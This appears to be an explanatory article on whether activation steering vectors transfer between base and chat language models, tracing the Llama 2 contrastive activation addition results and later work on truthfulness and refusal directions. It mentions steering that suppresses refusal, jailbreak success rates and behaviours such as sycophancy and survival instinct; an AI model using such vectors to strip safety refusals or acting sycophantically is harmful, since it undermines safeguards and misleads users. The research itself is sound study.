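# Transfer of steering vectors between base and RLHF chat models

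## Steering vectors and what it means for one to transfer

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes from the text so far to predict the next word. Adding the vector to the activations while the model generates text makes some behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes that behaviour less likely. Researchers have built steering vectors for many behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusing requests and answering in a particular language. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so it requires no retraining.

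Developers build chat assistants from base models, which have learned only to predict text. A steering vector from the base model might therefore also steer the chat model, or the reverse. If it does, some of what drives the chat model's behaviour may predate its training as an assistant. How much a successful transfer shows depends on exactly what carried over, which takes some technical definitions to state.

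### The two models and the residual stream

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta made both kinds of model. The base models learned to predict 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text. To make the chat models, Meta first used supervised finetuning on 27,540 prompts with example answers, then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compared about 1.4 million pairs of answers, and Meta trained two reward models to predict their choices, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It then trained the chat model to give answers that scored well. Safety finetuning is the part of this process meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful behaviour. Post-training is everything after the initial text prediction.

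In one of its two RLHF methods, Meta sampled several answers per prompt from the 70-billion-parameter model only, then trained on the best-scored ones. The 7B and 13B chat models therefore learned partly by imitating a larger model, which matters for anyone who generalises from them. Training recipes have since changed. The OLMo-3 models in *AntiPaSTO* (2026) go through supervised finetuning, then direct preference optimisation (which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model), then reinforcement learning. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a growing use of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

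Post-training changes a model's weights but not its architecture. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B both have 32 layers and a residual stream, which is a running vector of 4,096 numbers at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads from this vector through a linear projection and adds its result back. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it, so a vector added partway through the model can change its output.

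### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method behind the best-known transfer result, and tested it on Llama 2. CAA starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that shows its opposite.

One of the paper's questions tests corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct or change the system. The model is told that its developers would like it to use more slang and less formal language, and is asked whether it consents. Answer (A) is "Yes, I consent to this change", and answer (B) is a refusal. CAA turns this into two prompts. Both contain the whole question and both answers, but one ends with the letter A and the other with B. Because only the letter differs, most of what the model computes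 about slang, formality or the question's wording is the same for both.

The next step is to run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at a chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter. Alex Turner, one of the paper's co-authors, explains in a companion post, *Steering Llama-2 with Contrastive Activation Additions* (2024), that by this position the prompt already contains an answer and the model is ready to justify it. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting the chat model continue after a forced answer, and it typically defended whichever letter it had been given.

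Subtracting the second recording from the first gives one difference vector. On its own it is noisy, and it also contains the plain difference between an A and a B. Averaging over many questions takes care of much of this, because the corrigible answer is sometimes (A) and sometimes (B), so that the letter's contribution tends to cancel while the behaviour's contribution adds up. For corrigibility the average ran over 290 questions, for sycophancy over 1,000. In symbols, the steering vector at layer $L$ is

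$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[a_L(p,c_p) - a_L(p,c_n)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of questions, $p$ is the text of a question, $c_p$ the letter that matches the behaviour, $c_n$ the other letter, and $a_L$ the activation at layer $L$ at that letter. This mean difference turns up all over the field. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that, up to scale, the refusal direction is the same kind of object, with harmful and harmless requests in place of the two answers.

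To steer, one adds the vector back while the model writes. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives the operation in its usual form:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at the chosen layer and $\alpha$ is a multiplier, positive for more of the behaviour and negative for less. CAA adds the scaled vector at every token position after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues also rescaled their vectors to the same length across behaviours, so that a multiplier of 1 adds a vector of the same size for each. They kept the multipliers modest because large ones degraded the text. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a multiplier of 1 and 0.45 with −1.

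A steering vector's label may not describe its effect. Turner warns that a vector called "corrigibility" need not produce the kind of corrigibility its makers had in mind. The paper's "Survival Instinct" vector, despite its name, points towards accepting shutdown. Under the grading prompt, an answer gets a 10 for expressing comfort with being switched off, and a sample answer from Llama 2 7B Chat with the vector added includes an invitation to unplug the model.

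### Measuring whether two vectors agree

Suppose someone now runs the same questions through the base model and the chat model and gets two vectors. The standard way to compare them is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In a three-dimensional toy example, suppose the base model's vector is (2, 1, 0) and the chat model's is (1.8, 1.2, 0.6). Their dot product is 3.6 + 1.2 + 0 = 4.8, and their lengths are about 2.236 and 2.245. Dividing the dot product by the product of the lengths gives 4.8 / 5.02, or about 0.96.

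A cosine similarity that would be low in three dimensions can be high in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096. Two random directions in that space are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so a similarity of 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above chance. But the two steering vectors come from the same questions and answer letters, so they can share components that have nothing to do with corrigibility. The similarity between vectors for *different* behaviours is therefore a more demanding baseline than the similarity between random vectors.

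The comparison also assumes that the two models use the same coordinates, which unrelated models don't. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would give a model with identical behaviour but different activation vectors. Sadeghi and Becker compared models from three families, so they had to fit a linear map between each pair on neutral text before transferring a direction. A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so one can try a vector from either model in the other without a map. But nothing guarantees that training has left the coordinates in place, so a high similarity is an empirical finding.

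If an experimenter formats prompts differently for the base and chat models, some of the gap between their vectors may come from the formatting. Chat models are trained to use a chat template, with special tokens that mark where the user's text and the reply begin. Panickssery and colleagues used Llama 2 Chat's recommended format for their prompts. A base model has learned no such template.

### Similar vectors, working transfer and shared use

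"Transfer" can refer to three different findings: the two models' vectors point the same way, a vector from one model changes the other's behaviour, or both models use the direction for the same purpose. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third, but discussions of transfer often treat them as one.

Cosine similarity compares two vectors but doesn't measure how the rest of the model uses them. For example, a behaviour might depend on a single number that the later layers compute as the dot product of the residual stream and a fixed read-out vector. Adding the earlier toy vector (2, 1, 0) shifts that number by 2 in a model whose read-out vector is (1, 0, 0), but by 0 in a model whose read-out vector is (0, 0, 1). The steering vector's length and its cosine similarity to any other vector are the same in both models.

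If the chat model's read-out is instead (0, 0, 1), its own vector, (1.8, 1.2, 0.6), shifts the behaviour by 0.6. The base model's vector has no effect, despite a similarity of 0.96, because the chat model's later layers respond only to the third component, which is zero in the base model's vector. Dissimilar vectors can also have the same effect. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a similarity of just 0.1, but each shifts a read-out of (1, 0, 0) by 1. Real models have many layers and non-linear steps between the added vector and the output, so no single read-out determines the effect, but pointing in the same direction and having the same effect are still different properties.

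Sadeghi and Becker found a related gap between detecting a concept and steering towards it in three instruction-tuned models. They tested a continuous range of directions, from the mean difference to one adjusted to separate two classes of text as cleanly as possible, to find which best *detects* a concept and which best *steers* towards it. For truthfulness and sentiment, the two best directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, with the best steering directions nearer the mean difference. Between model families, a transferred detector kept 81 to 91 per cent of the receiving model's above-chance performance, and the transferred mean difference kept less of its steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs. Nine of those pairs were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance, so this is only a tendency. It does suggest that detecting a concept in two models with the same direction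 is easier than steering both with the same direction.

A vector's length also affects steering, but cosine similarity ignores it. The vectors (1, 0.5, 0) and (2, 1, 0) point in exactly the same direction, but the first has half the effect. If a base model's vector is shorter than the chat model's, transfer can appear to fail at a multiplier of 1 but work well at 2. Lengthening a vector also disturbs more of the model's behaviour, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at an equal side effect, which they measured as the change in next-word predictions on neutral sentences.

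Even a clean transfer does not show that both models use the direction in the same way, because the experiment steers only one of them. If the base model's vector makes the chat model more corrigible, that is evidence about what the chat model does with the direction. Finding out what the base model does with it requires steering the base model as well, ideally with both vectors. The effects can differ. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found base and reasoning-model vectors with a similarity of about 0.74 that both steered the reasoning model but did not have that effect in the base model.

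A base model may have a direction, and even use it, but still show no effect in a particular steering test. *AntiPaSTO* reports that the base version of OLMo-3 did not respond to steering at all, and suggests that this was because the model could not follow the test's instructions.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) name the two kinds of transfer in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Forward transfer applies a vector from the base model to the post-trained model, and backward transfer applies a vector from the post-trained model to the base. Forward transfer helps show whether the chat model still responds to something that was present before post-training. Backward transfer helps show whether the base model can already act on a direction extracted from the chat model. It can succeed where forward transfer fails, for instance if post-training sharpened a direction that appears only faintly in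 the base model's own activations.

Success in either case is a matter of degree. Du and colleagues measure it against the receiving model's own vector, so a base vector transfers well if it steers the post-trained model about as strongly as that model's own vector does. This is a sensible baseline, but a transferred vector can exceed it. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) reports base models that followed instructions better with vectors from their instruction-tuned counterparts than with their own. In one of its tests, a conciseness vector from the instruction-tuned Gemma 9B shortened the base model's answers, and a larger multiplier shortened them further.

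## The Llama 2 experiment and how its result changed

The best-known transfer result is forward transfer. In the published version of the CAA paper, Panickssery and colleagues added steering vectors from the Llama 2 7B base model to the chat model and found that the chat model's answers shifted. People often reverse this result and say that chat vectors steered the base model. The first two versions of the paper tested both directions and found almost no effect in either. Later versions leave out the chat-to-base test, and the published version reports the positive base-to-chat result in place of the earlier negative one.

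### From negligible to significant transfer

The work began with a one-day experiment on Llama 2 7B. Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky, posted a rough write-up of it in October 2023. She used the same method as CAA to extract vectors from the base and chat models for sycophancy, agreeableness, survival instinct, power-seeking and a few other traits, but did not steer either model. The cosine similarity between the two models' vectors was close to 1 in the first layers, then fell about halfway to its eventual minimum. For some behaviours it climbed back to about 0.9 around layer 11 before falling again.

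The first version of the paper, from December 2023, has a similar curve for sycophancy, with similarity declining through the network except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. Panickssery and colleagues also added a test that the October write-up lacked, steering the chat model with base vectors and the base model with chat vectors. They concluded that the effect "transfers a little but the magnitude of the change is insignificant". The second version, later that month, kept this conclusion. In the January 2024 announcement of the paper, Alex Turner says the team investigated both base and chat models, but reports no transfer between them.

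In the third version, from March 2024, Panickssery and colleagues cover only transfer from base to chat and write that the effect "transfers significantly, especially between layers 10 and 15". They kept that result in the final version, from July, and published the paper in August at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Someone who read the paper in January could therefore cite it for the opposite finding from someone who read it in April. Neither statement comes with a significance test, so "insignificant" and "significantly" are best read as descriptions of size.

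### What could explain the change

Panickssery and colleagues don't explain why the result changed. Their set-up changed in several ways between the first version and the last:

| | First version (December 2023) | Final version (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of transfer | Both | Base to chat |
| Behaviours in the paper | Sycophancy, hallucination, corrigibility, power-seeking, survival instinct, myopia, coordination with other AIs | The same, with refusal in place of power-seeking |
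| Length of vectors | Rescaled only in the hallucination tests | Rescaled to match across behaviours |
| Layers | 15 in most steering tests | A range of layers |
| Multipliers | −1.5 to 1.5 in the sycophancy tests | −1 and 1 |
| Reported transfer | Negligible | Significant, especially at layers 10 to 15 |

Any account of which difference mattered is inference. A little geometry suggests that the early negative result is the stranger of the two. Let $v$ be the chat model's vector and $u$ the base model's, with cosine similarity $c$ and a length ratio $r = \|u\|/\|v\|$. The base vector then splits into a part along the chat vector and a part at right angles to it:

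$$u = r\left(c\,v + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;w\right)$$

Here $w$ is perpendicular to $v$ and has the same length. If the chat model's response were proportional to the added vector and $w$ had no effect, the base vector would have $rc$ times the effect of the chat model's own vector. With equal lengths and a similarity of 0.9, that is 90 per cent of the effect. At the same similarity, the base vector would have to be about a ninth as long as the chat vector to have only 10 per cent of the effect. Either assumption could fail (the perpendicular part might well counteract the behaviour, for example), but a similarity of 0.9 would usually suggest some transfer.

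Vector length is therefore an obvious possible explanation. If the base vectors were much shorter, the later rescaling might have removed that disadvantage. But Panickssery and colleagues say only that they matched lengths across behaviours, not that they matched the base model's vectors to the chat model's. If they rescaled each model's vectors separately, any difference in length between the two models' vectors would have remained.

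The choice of layer could also have contributed. The first version doesn't specify the layer for its transfer test, but it used layer 15 for most of its steering. Layer 15 is at the edge of the range where the third version found the strongest transfer. A test at layer 15 alone could have missed a larger effect at layer 11 or 12, although it would probably still have shown some effect.

A third possibility is that the two results cover different behaviours. The first version's similarity plot is for sycophancy, and the caption of its transfer figure doesn't name a behaviour. If that figure also covers only sycophancy, the later result may be partly due to other behaviours that transfer better. The October write-up somewhat supports this, because only some behaviours showed the second rise in similarity.

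The other differences between the versions seem less likely to explain the changed result. The final version used a narrower range of multipliers, which alone would make effects smaller. More data is also an unlikely explanation, since the first version already describes averaging over hundreds or thousands of question pairs. The change could also come from a corrected error. The team published its code, so rerunning both directions with raw and rescaled vectors could resolve much of the uncertainty.

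The result for backward transfer, from chat to base, is harder to interpret. If the early test was too weak to detect forward transfer, it was probably too weak to detect backward transfer as well, and its negative result is poor evidence that backward transfer fails. Later versions of the CAA paper don't replace it with a better test, so the paper leaves open whether steering vectors transfer backward in Llama 2.

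### Whether training changed the middle layers less

In every version, Panickssery and colleagues conclude from the peak in the similarity curve that RLHF has a smaller effect on how the model represents information between layers 7 and 15. In the first version, they also projected the sycophancy vectors of both models onto two principal components, the two directions in which the vectors vary most. The two sets of points stayed close until layer 11, separated, and met again at layer 15, where sycophancy steering worked best. They suggested that the layers RLHF changes least might also be the ones where steering works best. But a two-dimensional plot of a 4,096-dimensional space discards most of the information, so vectors that land on the same point can still differ in the other dimensions.

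The similarity curve is better evidence, but it is harder to interpret in the early layers. The vectors are even more alike there than at the peak, which may be due to the multiple-choice format rather than to training having changed those layers least. The letters cancel out of a steering vector completely only if the answer showing the behaviour is (A) in half the questions. If it is (A) in a fraction $f$ of them, the average still contains $2f-1$ times the difference between the letters.

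Panickssery and colleagues mention randomising the answer letters for two general benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, but don't report whether they balanced the letters in the behaviour datasets. Even a coin flip for each question would leave some of the letter difference, typically about 1/√290, or 6 per cent, for the 290 corrigibility questions and about 3 per cent for the 1,000 sycophancy questions.

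Six per cent of the letter difference is small compared with the behaviour difference where behaviour changes the activations a lot, but in the first layers behaviour may change them very little. Suppose that at some early layer the letter difference has length 10 and the behaviour difference has length 0.3. The leftover letter component then has length 0.6, twice that of the behaviour difference. The base and chat models probably represent the letters A and B almost identically, so their steering vectors at that layer would look almost identical too, however much RLHF had changed the representation of sycophancy or corrigibility. The plots in the first version of the paper are consistent with this. They show activations clustering by letter throughout, but by behaviour only in later layers.

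The peak in the middle layers is harder to dismiss this way, because the answer letter should make up less of the vector as the behaviour makes up more. One could check by comparing, say, the base model's sycophancy vector with the chat model's myopia vector. If they were also highly similar around layer 11, the peak would reflect something common to all the multiple-choice questions.

Prompt format could distort the curve in the other direction. The team used Llama 2's chat format. According to a reply in the comments on Turner's announcement, *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, they also used one system prompt throughout, which told the assistant to be helpful, honest and concise. The paper doesn't give the format for the base model. In earlier sycophancy experiments, Panickssery had given the base model plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels instead. If the formats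 differed here too, training may have changed the representations less than the curve suggests.

The remaining gap also can't be attributed specifically to RLHF, because the chat model went through supervised finetuning as well. Separating the effects of the two stages would require a checkpoint from between them.

The base vectors worked best at layers 10 to 15, which seems to support the conclusion that training left the middle layers relatively intact. But layers also differ in how well steering works. In the first version, the chat model's own vectors had their largest effects at layers 15 to 17, and for sycophancy in the 13B model the effect shrank towards the end of the network. A base vector could therefore fail at layer 25 because no vector has much effect there. Dividing the base vector's effect by that of the chat model's own vector at the same layer would correct for this difference.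 If the ratio also peaked in the middle layers, it would be much stronger evidence that training had left them relatively intact.

### How far the test reaches

The transfer test measures how much probability the chat model gives to the answer letter that matches a behaviour, averaged over 50 held-out questions. Fifty questions are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. If the effect of steering had a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the average would have a standard error of 0.2/√50, or about 0.03, so a true shift of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from zero. This limitation matters more for transfer than for ordinary steering, because a transferred vector may have only a fraction of the ordinary effect, and the first version describes even the ordinary effects on multiple-choice questions as modest.

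Leftover letter differences are a smaller worry here than for the similarity curve. A vector that simply made the model favour (A) would look like behavioural steering only if (A) was the behaviour's answer in more than half of the test questions. Suppose (A) was the behaviour's answer in 30 of the 50 questions, and the vector raised the probability of (A) by 0.1 on every question. The behaviour would appear to rise by 0.1 on those 30 questions and fall by 0.1 on the other 20, an average gain of only 0.02.

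*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a later comparison of CAA with other ways of reducing sycophancy, avoids the problem by asking each of its 300 questions with the answer options in both orders. It does this because one of its models, Gemma, chose (A) 93 per cent of the time. It also steers with ten random vectors to see how much any vector of that size changes the answers.

Panickssery and colleagues don't report a random-vector control for transfer. A random vector would move the answers in the expected direction about half the time, so chance would be unlikely to explain a consistent shift across several behaviours. A consistent shift across neighbouring layers is weaker evidence, because those layers have similar vectors and so don't provide independent tests.

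A vector for an unrelated concept would be a stricter control than a random vector. In 2023, a commenter on Panickssery's earlier post about the base model, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, asked for this control and suggested a contrast such as love and hate. If the base model's love–hate vector also made the chat model more sycophantic, the transfer would have little to do with sycophancy.

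The multiple-choice format also limits the result. The team both extracted the vectors and scored the transfer at answer letters, and success on letters doesn't guarantee similar success in free text. In the team's own finetuning experiment, the 7B chat model trained on sycophantic answers picked the sycophantic letter on about 95 per cent of held-out questions, but the share of sycophantic free-text answers rose only from 8 to 12.5 per cent, according to Alex Turner's figures. Steering with the chat model's own vector generalised better, raising that share to 22 per cent. Base vectors might generalise equally well, but the paper tests their transfer only on multiple-choice questions. It also compares only the 7B models, although it steers the 13B chat model elsewhere.

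Panickssery and colleagues included refusal among the seven behaviours in the final version, but their discussion of transfer gives no separate result for it and no numerical effect size for any behaviour. The missing refusal result is the largest gap for the question of safety finetuning, because sycophancy and myopia could carry over from the base model even if refusal came almost entirely from safety finetuning.

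## Truthfulness and refusal in later models

Later experiments showed that a truthfulness vector from a base model steers the chat model about as well as the chat model's own vector does. A refusal vector from a base model usually has a much weaker effect in the chat model, although refusal vectors from chat models work well in base models.

### Truthfulness transfers almost fully

Du and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on short factual statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Truthfulness here means whether the model treats a statement as true, not whether it is honest with users. The truthfulness vector is the mean difference between activations on true and false statements. Llama's base and chat vectors had high cosine similarity.

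To test steering, Du and colleagues needed a task that a base model can also do. They began each prompt with four labelled examples, two true and two false, and ended it with a new statement and the words "This statement is:". Both models then continued with TRUE or FALSE.

They scored the result with an *intervention effect*, the share of the possible change that steering achieves. Let $P$ be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE before steering, and $\tilde P$ the same quantity afterwards. Then

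$$\text{IE} = \frac{\tilde P - P}{T - P}$$

where the target $T$ is 1 for false statements, which steering should turn to TRUE, and −1 for true ones. Suppose a model gives a false statement a 5 per cent chance of TRUE and a 95 per cent chance of FALSE, so that $P$ is −0.9. If steering changes this to 90 and 10 per cent, $\tilde P$ is 0.8 and the effect is 1.7/1.9, or about 0.89. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means a complete flip.

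On the statements about cities, the base vector scored 0.90 in Llama's chat model and the chat model's own vector scored 0.88. Across six datasets, the difference between the two ranged from −0.03 to 0.04, and in Mistral it was never more than 0.02. The vectors also worked on topics they weren't built from. Du and colleagues built the vector for each test from the other five datasets, so the one that flipped answers about cities came from statements about subjects such as animals, inventors and Spanish words. In the Llama base model, the base vector scored from 0.61 to 0.83.

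This is much stronger evidence of forward transfer than the Llama 2 result, because it includes effect sizes and a comparison with the chat model's own vector. The vector's meaning is less certain. The paper's main text describes extracting it at the last token of a prompt that includes the four examples, where the model is about to write TRUE or FALSE. If so, the vector could partly work by making the model more likely to write one of those two words. According to an appendix, the extraction used bare statements instead, which would make this less of a concern.

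Du and colleagues also tested how the models represent individual facts. They ran a model on a true statement, copied some of its activations into a run on a similar false statement, and checked whether the answer moved towards TRUE. Copying from the base model into the chat model almost always worked, but copying from chat to base often failed. They conclude that the chat model can still use the base model's representations of facts but has also developed new ones. For refusal, transfer works better from chat to base than from base to chat.

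### Base models also refuse

Base models can refuse harmful requests, although researchers commonly assumed that models learn to do so only during finetuning. A September 2024 experiment, which Du and colleagues later extended, tested the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48 per cent of 100 harmful requests on average, compared with 90 per cent for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3 per cent of harmless requests. The experimenters counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

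They then extracted refusal directions from the base and chat models, using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and added them to the base models. In Qwen and Gemma, directions from either source raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88 per cent. Directions from both sources also made the base models refuse harmless requests. Backward transfer therefore worked in these two models, and the experimenters concluded that chat finetuning had strengthened an existing mechanism.

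LLaMA 1 was an exception. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Vectors from either model could make the base model refuse more, but with its own vector it often gave what the experimenters called "incompetent refusals", claiming not to understand the request or not to be able to do it. The experimenters saw this as a sign that finetuning had changed the refusal mechanism more in LLaMA 1 than in the newer models. They noted that LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model, which might explain some of the difference.

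### How pure the base models were

Critics objected that Qwen and Gemma might not be base models in the usual sense. The technical report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining data that included text written by earlier Qwen models and, "similar to previous Qwen models", instruction data. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. If pretraining data contain chatbot conversations, or few examples of people complying with harmful requests, a model is more likely to refuse even without finetuning.

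The experimenters accepted possible contamination of the training data with chatbot text as a limitation for Qwen and Gemma. But LLaMA 1's web data dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it still refused about half the time. Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public dataset, the Pile, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests. So contamination can't explain every refusal by a base model, though it may well explain why the newer models' refusals sound like a chatbot's.

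Pythia's result also shows how much the prompt matters. When the experimenters added Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, often by claiming incompetence. A base model continues a text, so its refusal rate depends partly on what it predicts a character called "Assistant" would say. One critic pointed out that it would probably refuse less often if the character were called a "henchman" instead.

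Some developers now deliberately include safety training in pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests base models that saw regular safety reflections during pretraining. In a jailbreak test before any finetuning, attacks succeeded 9.89 per cent of the time against the ordinary base model, and 2.92 and 1.01 per cent of the time against the two modified ones. If a steering vector transferred from a base model like these to its chat version, that wouldn't show that the behaviour arose without safety training.

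### Base refusal vectors in chat models

Du and colleagues tested the opposite direction of transfer. They took refusal vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, added them while each model answered 100 harmless requests, and counted the replies that opened with a refusal phrase. The percentages were:

| Model being steered | No steering | Base model's vector | Own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
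| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised finetuning only | 1 | 85 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 0 | 8 | 100 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 3 | 27 | 68 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 2 | 9 | 75 |

In the Llama family, the base model's refusal vector also had very low cosine similarity with the refusal vectors of both finetuned models. In experiments that suppress refusal rather than induce it, base vectors have likewise been less effective in chat models than the chat models' own vectors.

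These results are compatible with the earlier ones on the same two model pairs, Qwen and Gemma. Chat vectors worked in the base models, but base vectors worked poorly in the chat models. This is the pattern to expect if post-training strengthened a direction that was weak in the base model.

The base vector induced refusal in 85 per cent of the supervised-finetuned model's replies, compared with 59 per cent in the base model it came from. This result is harder to reconcile with the paper's general conclusion that refusal has "limited forward transferability". Du and colleagues call the case abnormal. They suggest that supervised finetuning makes a model easy to steer into refusing, and that the chat model's later training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced this tendency.

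The comparison doesn't fully support that explanation, because the two models come from different training runs. The supervised model comes from Tülu 3, an open training recipe, and the chat model is Meta's own, so they differ in their finetuning data as well as in whether they went through DPO. Testing the base vector on a later checkpoint of Tülu 3 would better isolate the effect of the training stage.

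A 2026 experiment held the data fixed and compared three ways of finetuning three base models, including Llama-3.1-8B: ordinary supervised finetuning, supervised finetuning on written-out reasoning, and a preference method called ORPO. The refusal directions from ordinary finetuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from finetuning on reasoning. Preference training therefore doesn't have to move the refusal direction far, although ORPO differs from DPO and the experiment didn't test vectors from the base models.

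Meta's chat model also responds to a vector other than its own. The vector from the Tülu model, which was finetuned separately, made it refuse 98 per cent of harmless requests. That vector therefore had whatever the base vector lacked.

The strength of the steering may matter as well. Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, so the 8 per cent result applies only to that strength. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that adding even a model's own refusal direction at its natural size had no effect in Mistral or Gemma, though it made Qwen and Llama models refuse benign prompts. Testing the base vector at several strengths would show whether it has no effect on the chat model or only works at a higher strength.

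### Harmfulness and refusal are different directions

A contrast between harmful and harmless requests can pick up both that a request is harmful and that the model is about to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that chat models represent these in different directions. A companion post with the same title reports that activations at the last token of the user's request group by whether the request is harmful, even when the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing tokens, they group by whether the model will refuse.

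Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a chat model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is more convincing because "No" is both the right answer for a harmless request and a refusal-like word. An unchanged "No" could therefore mean that the model's judgement stayed the same or that the vector pushed it towards saying no. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and finetunes models to couple the two directions.

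A simple calculation shows how this could weaken a base model's refusal vector. Suppose a model's activations shift by $R$ when it is about to refuse and by $H$ when the request is harmful. If it refuses a fraction $p_h$ of harmful requests and $p_n$ of harmless ones, the average difference between the two sets is

$$v = (p_h - p_n)\,R + H$$

In Du and colleagues' tests, the Llama base model refused 21 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones, so its vector contains $0.20R$. The chat model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests and 0 per cent of harmless ones, so its vector contains $0.98R$. If $R$ and $H$ were the same in both models, the base vector would push towards refusal only about a fifth as strongly as the chat vector. That might be enough to make the Tülu model refuse, but not Meta's.

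But this can't fully explain the results. If $R$ and $H$ are at right angles, then whatever their lengths, the formula implies a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between the two vectors, but Du and colleagues found a very low one. The $H$ part should also have induced some refusals, given what Zhao and colleagues found. Either finetuning changed these directions, or the two vectors measure different things.

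Some of the low similarity may come from comparing vectors taken at different token positions. Du and colleagues chose the position that worked best for each model, which for Llama was the fourth token from the end of the prompt in the base model, the second from the end in the supervised model and the last in the chat model. With the base model's short "User" and "Assistant" template, the fourth token from the end is probably at or near the end of the request. According to Zhao and colleagues, a chat model represents harmfulness there and refusal at the last token. For Qwen and Gemma, however, Du and colleagues used the last token in both models, and the base vectors still had much less effect than the chat models' own.

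A study of OLMo 3 7B tracked the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests through training, at one fixed layer. Vectors from late in pretraining changed the final chat model's refusal rate modestly but in the expected direction, and vectors from any stage of post-training had much larger effects. The vector changed most between the base model and supervised finetuning, then changed little through DPO and the final stage. These results fit partial transfer from earlier to later checkpoints better than no transfer, and they give little support to the idea that DPO was responsible for the change.

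### Why answer letters might transfer better

The Llama 2 experiment, in which base vectors did steer the chat model, contrasted answer letters instead, so the harmfulness of the request cancelled out. In terms of the formula above, forcing the letter also ensures that half of the prompts contain a refusing answer and half a complying one, however rarely the base model would refuse on its own. This should give a cleaner refusal vector than comparing harmful with harmless requests.

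The vector may be for something slightly different, though. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that hazardous questions activate the refusal direction of Llama-3.1-8B less in multiple-choice form than when the model answers freely. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, but the difference was close to zero and the samples were small. The doubt about whether results from multiple-choice letters carry over to free text therefore applies to refusal in particular.

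In the truthfulness test, as in CAA, the model chooses between two fixed answers, and the prompt shows even the base model what to do. The refusal tests on Llama-3.1, Qwen and Gemma used free text, so the difference between the truthfulness and refusal results may be partly due to format. An experiment could check this by giving the base and chat models examples of requests labelled ANSWER or REFUSE, extracting a vector from that task, and testing it on both the labels and free text.

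### More than one kind of refusal

Refusal directions are also a real example of dissimilar vectors having much the same effect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for eleven kinds of refusal from the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. These included refusing to help with crimes, turning down incomplete requests and refusing harmless requests by mistake. The directions for hate speech and crime were close, with a similarity of 0.92, but others were almost unrelated. The direction for incomplete requests had a similarity of 0.13 with one of the safety directions and −0.06 with the one for mistaken refusals.

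Steering along any of these nearly perpendicular directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, although some of the non-safety directions took effect more gradually. The style of the responses changed most. Some directions produced warnings about harm, and the one for incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion. If such different directions within one chat model can all cause refusal, the low similarity between base and chat vectors is weak evidence about whether they transfer. The 8 per cent result in Llama's chat model is more important.

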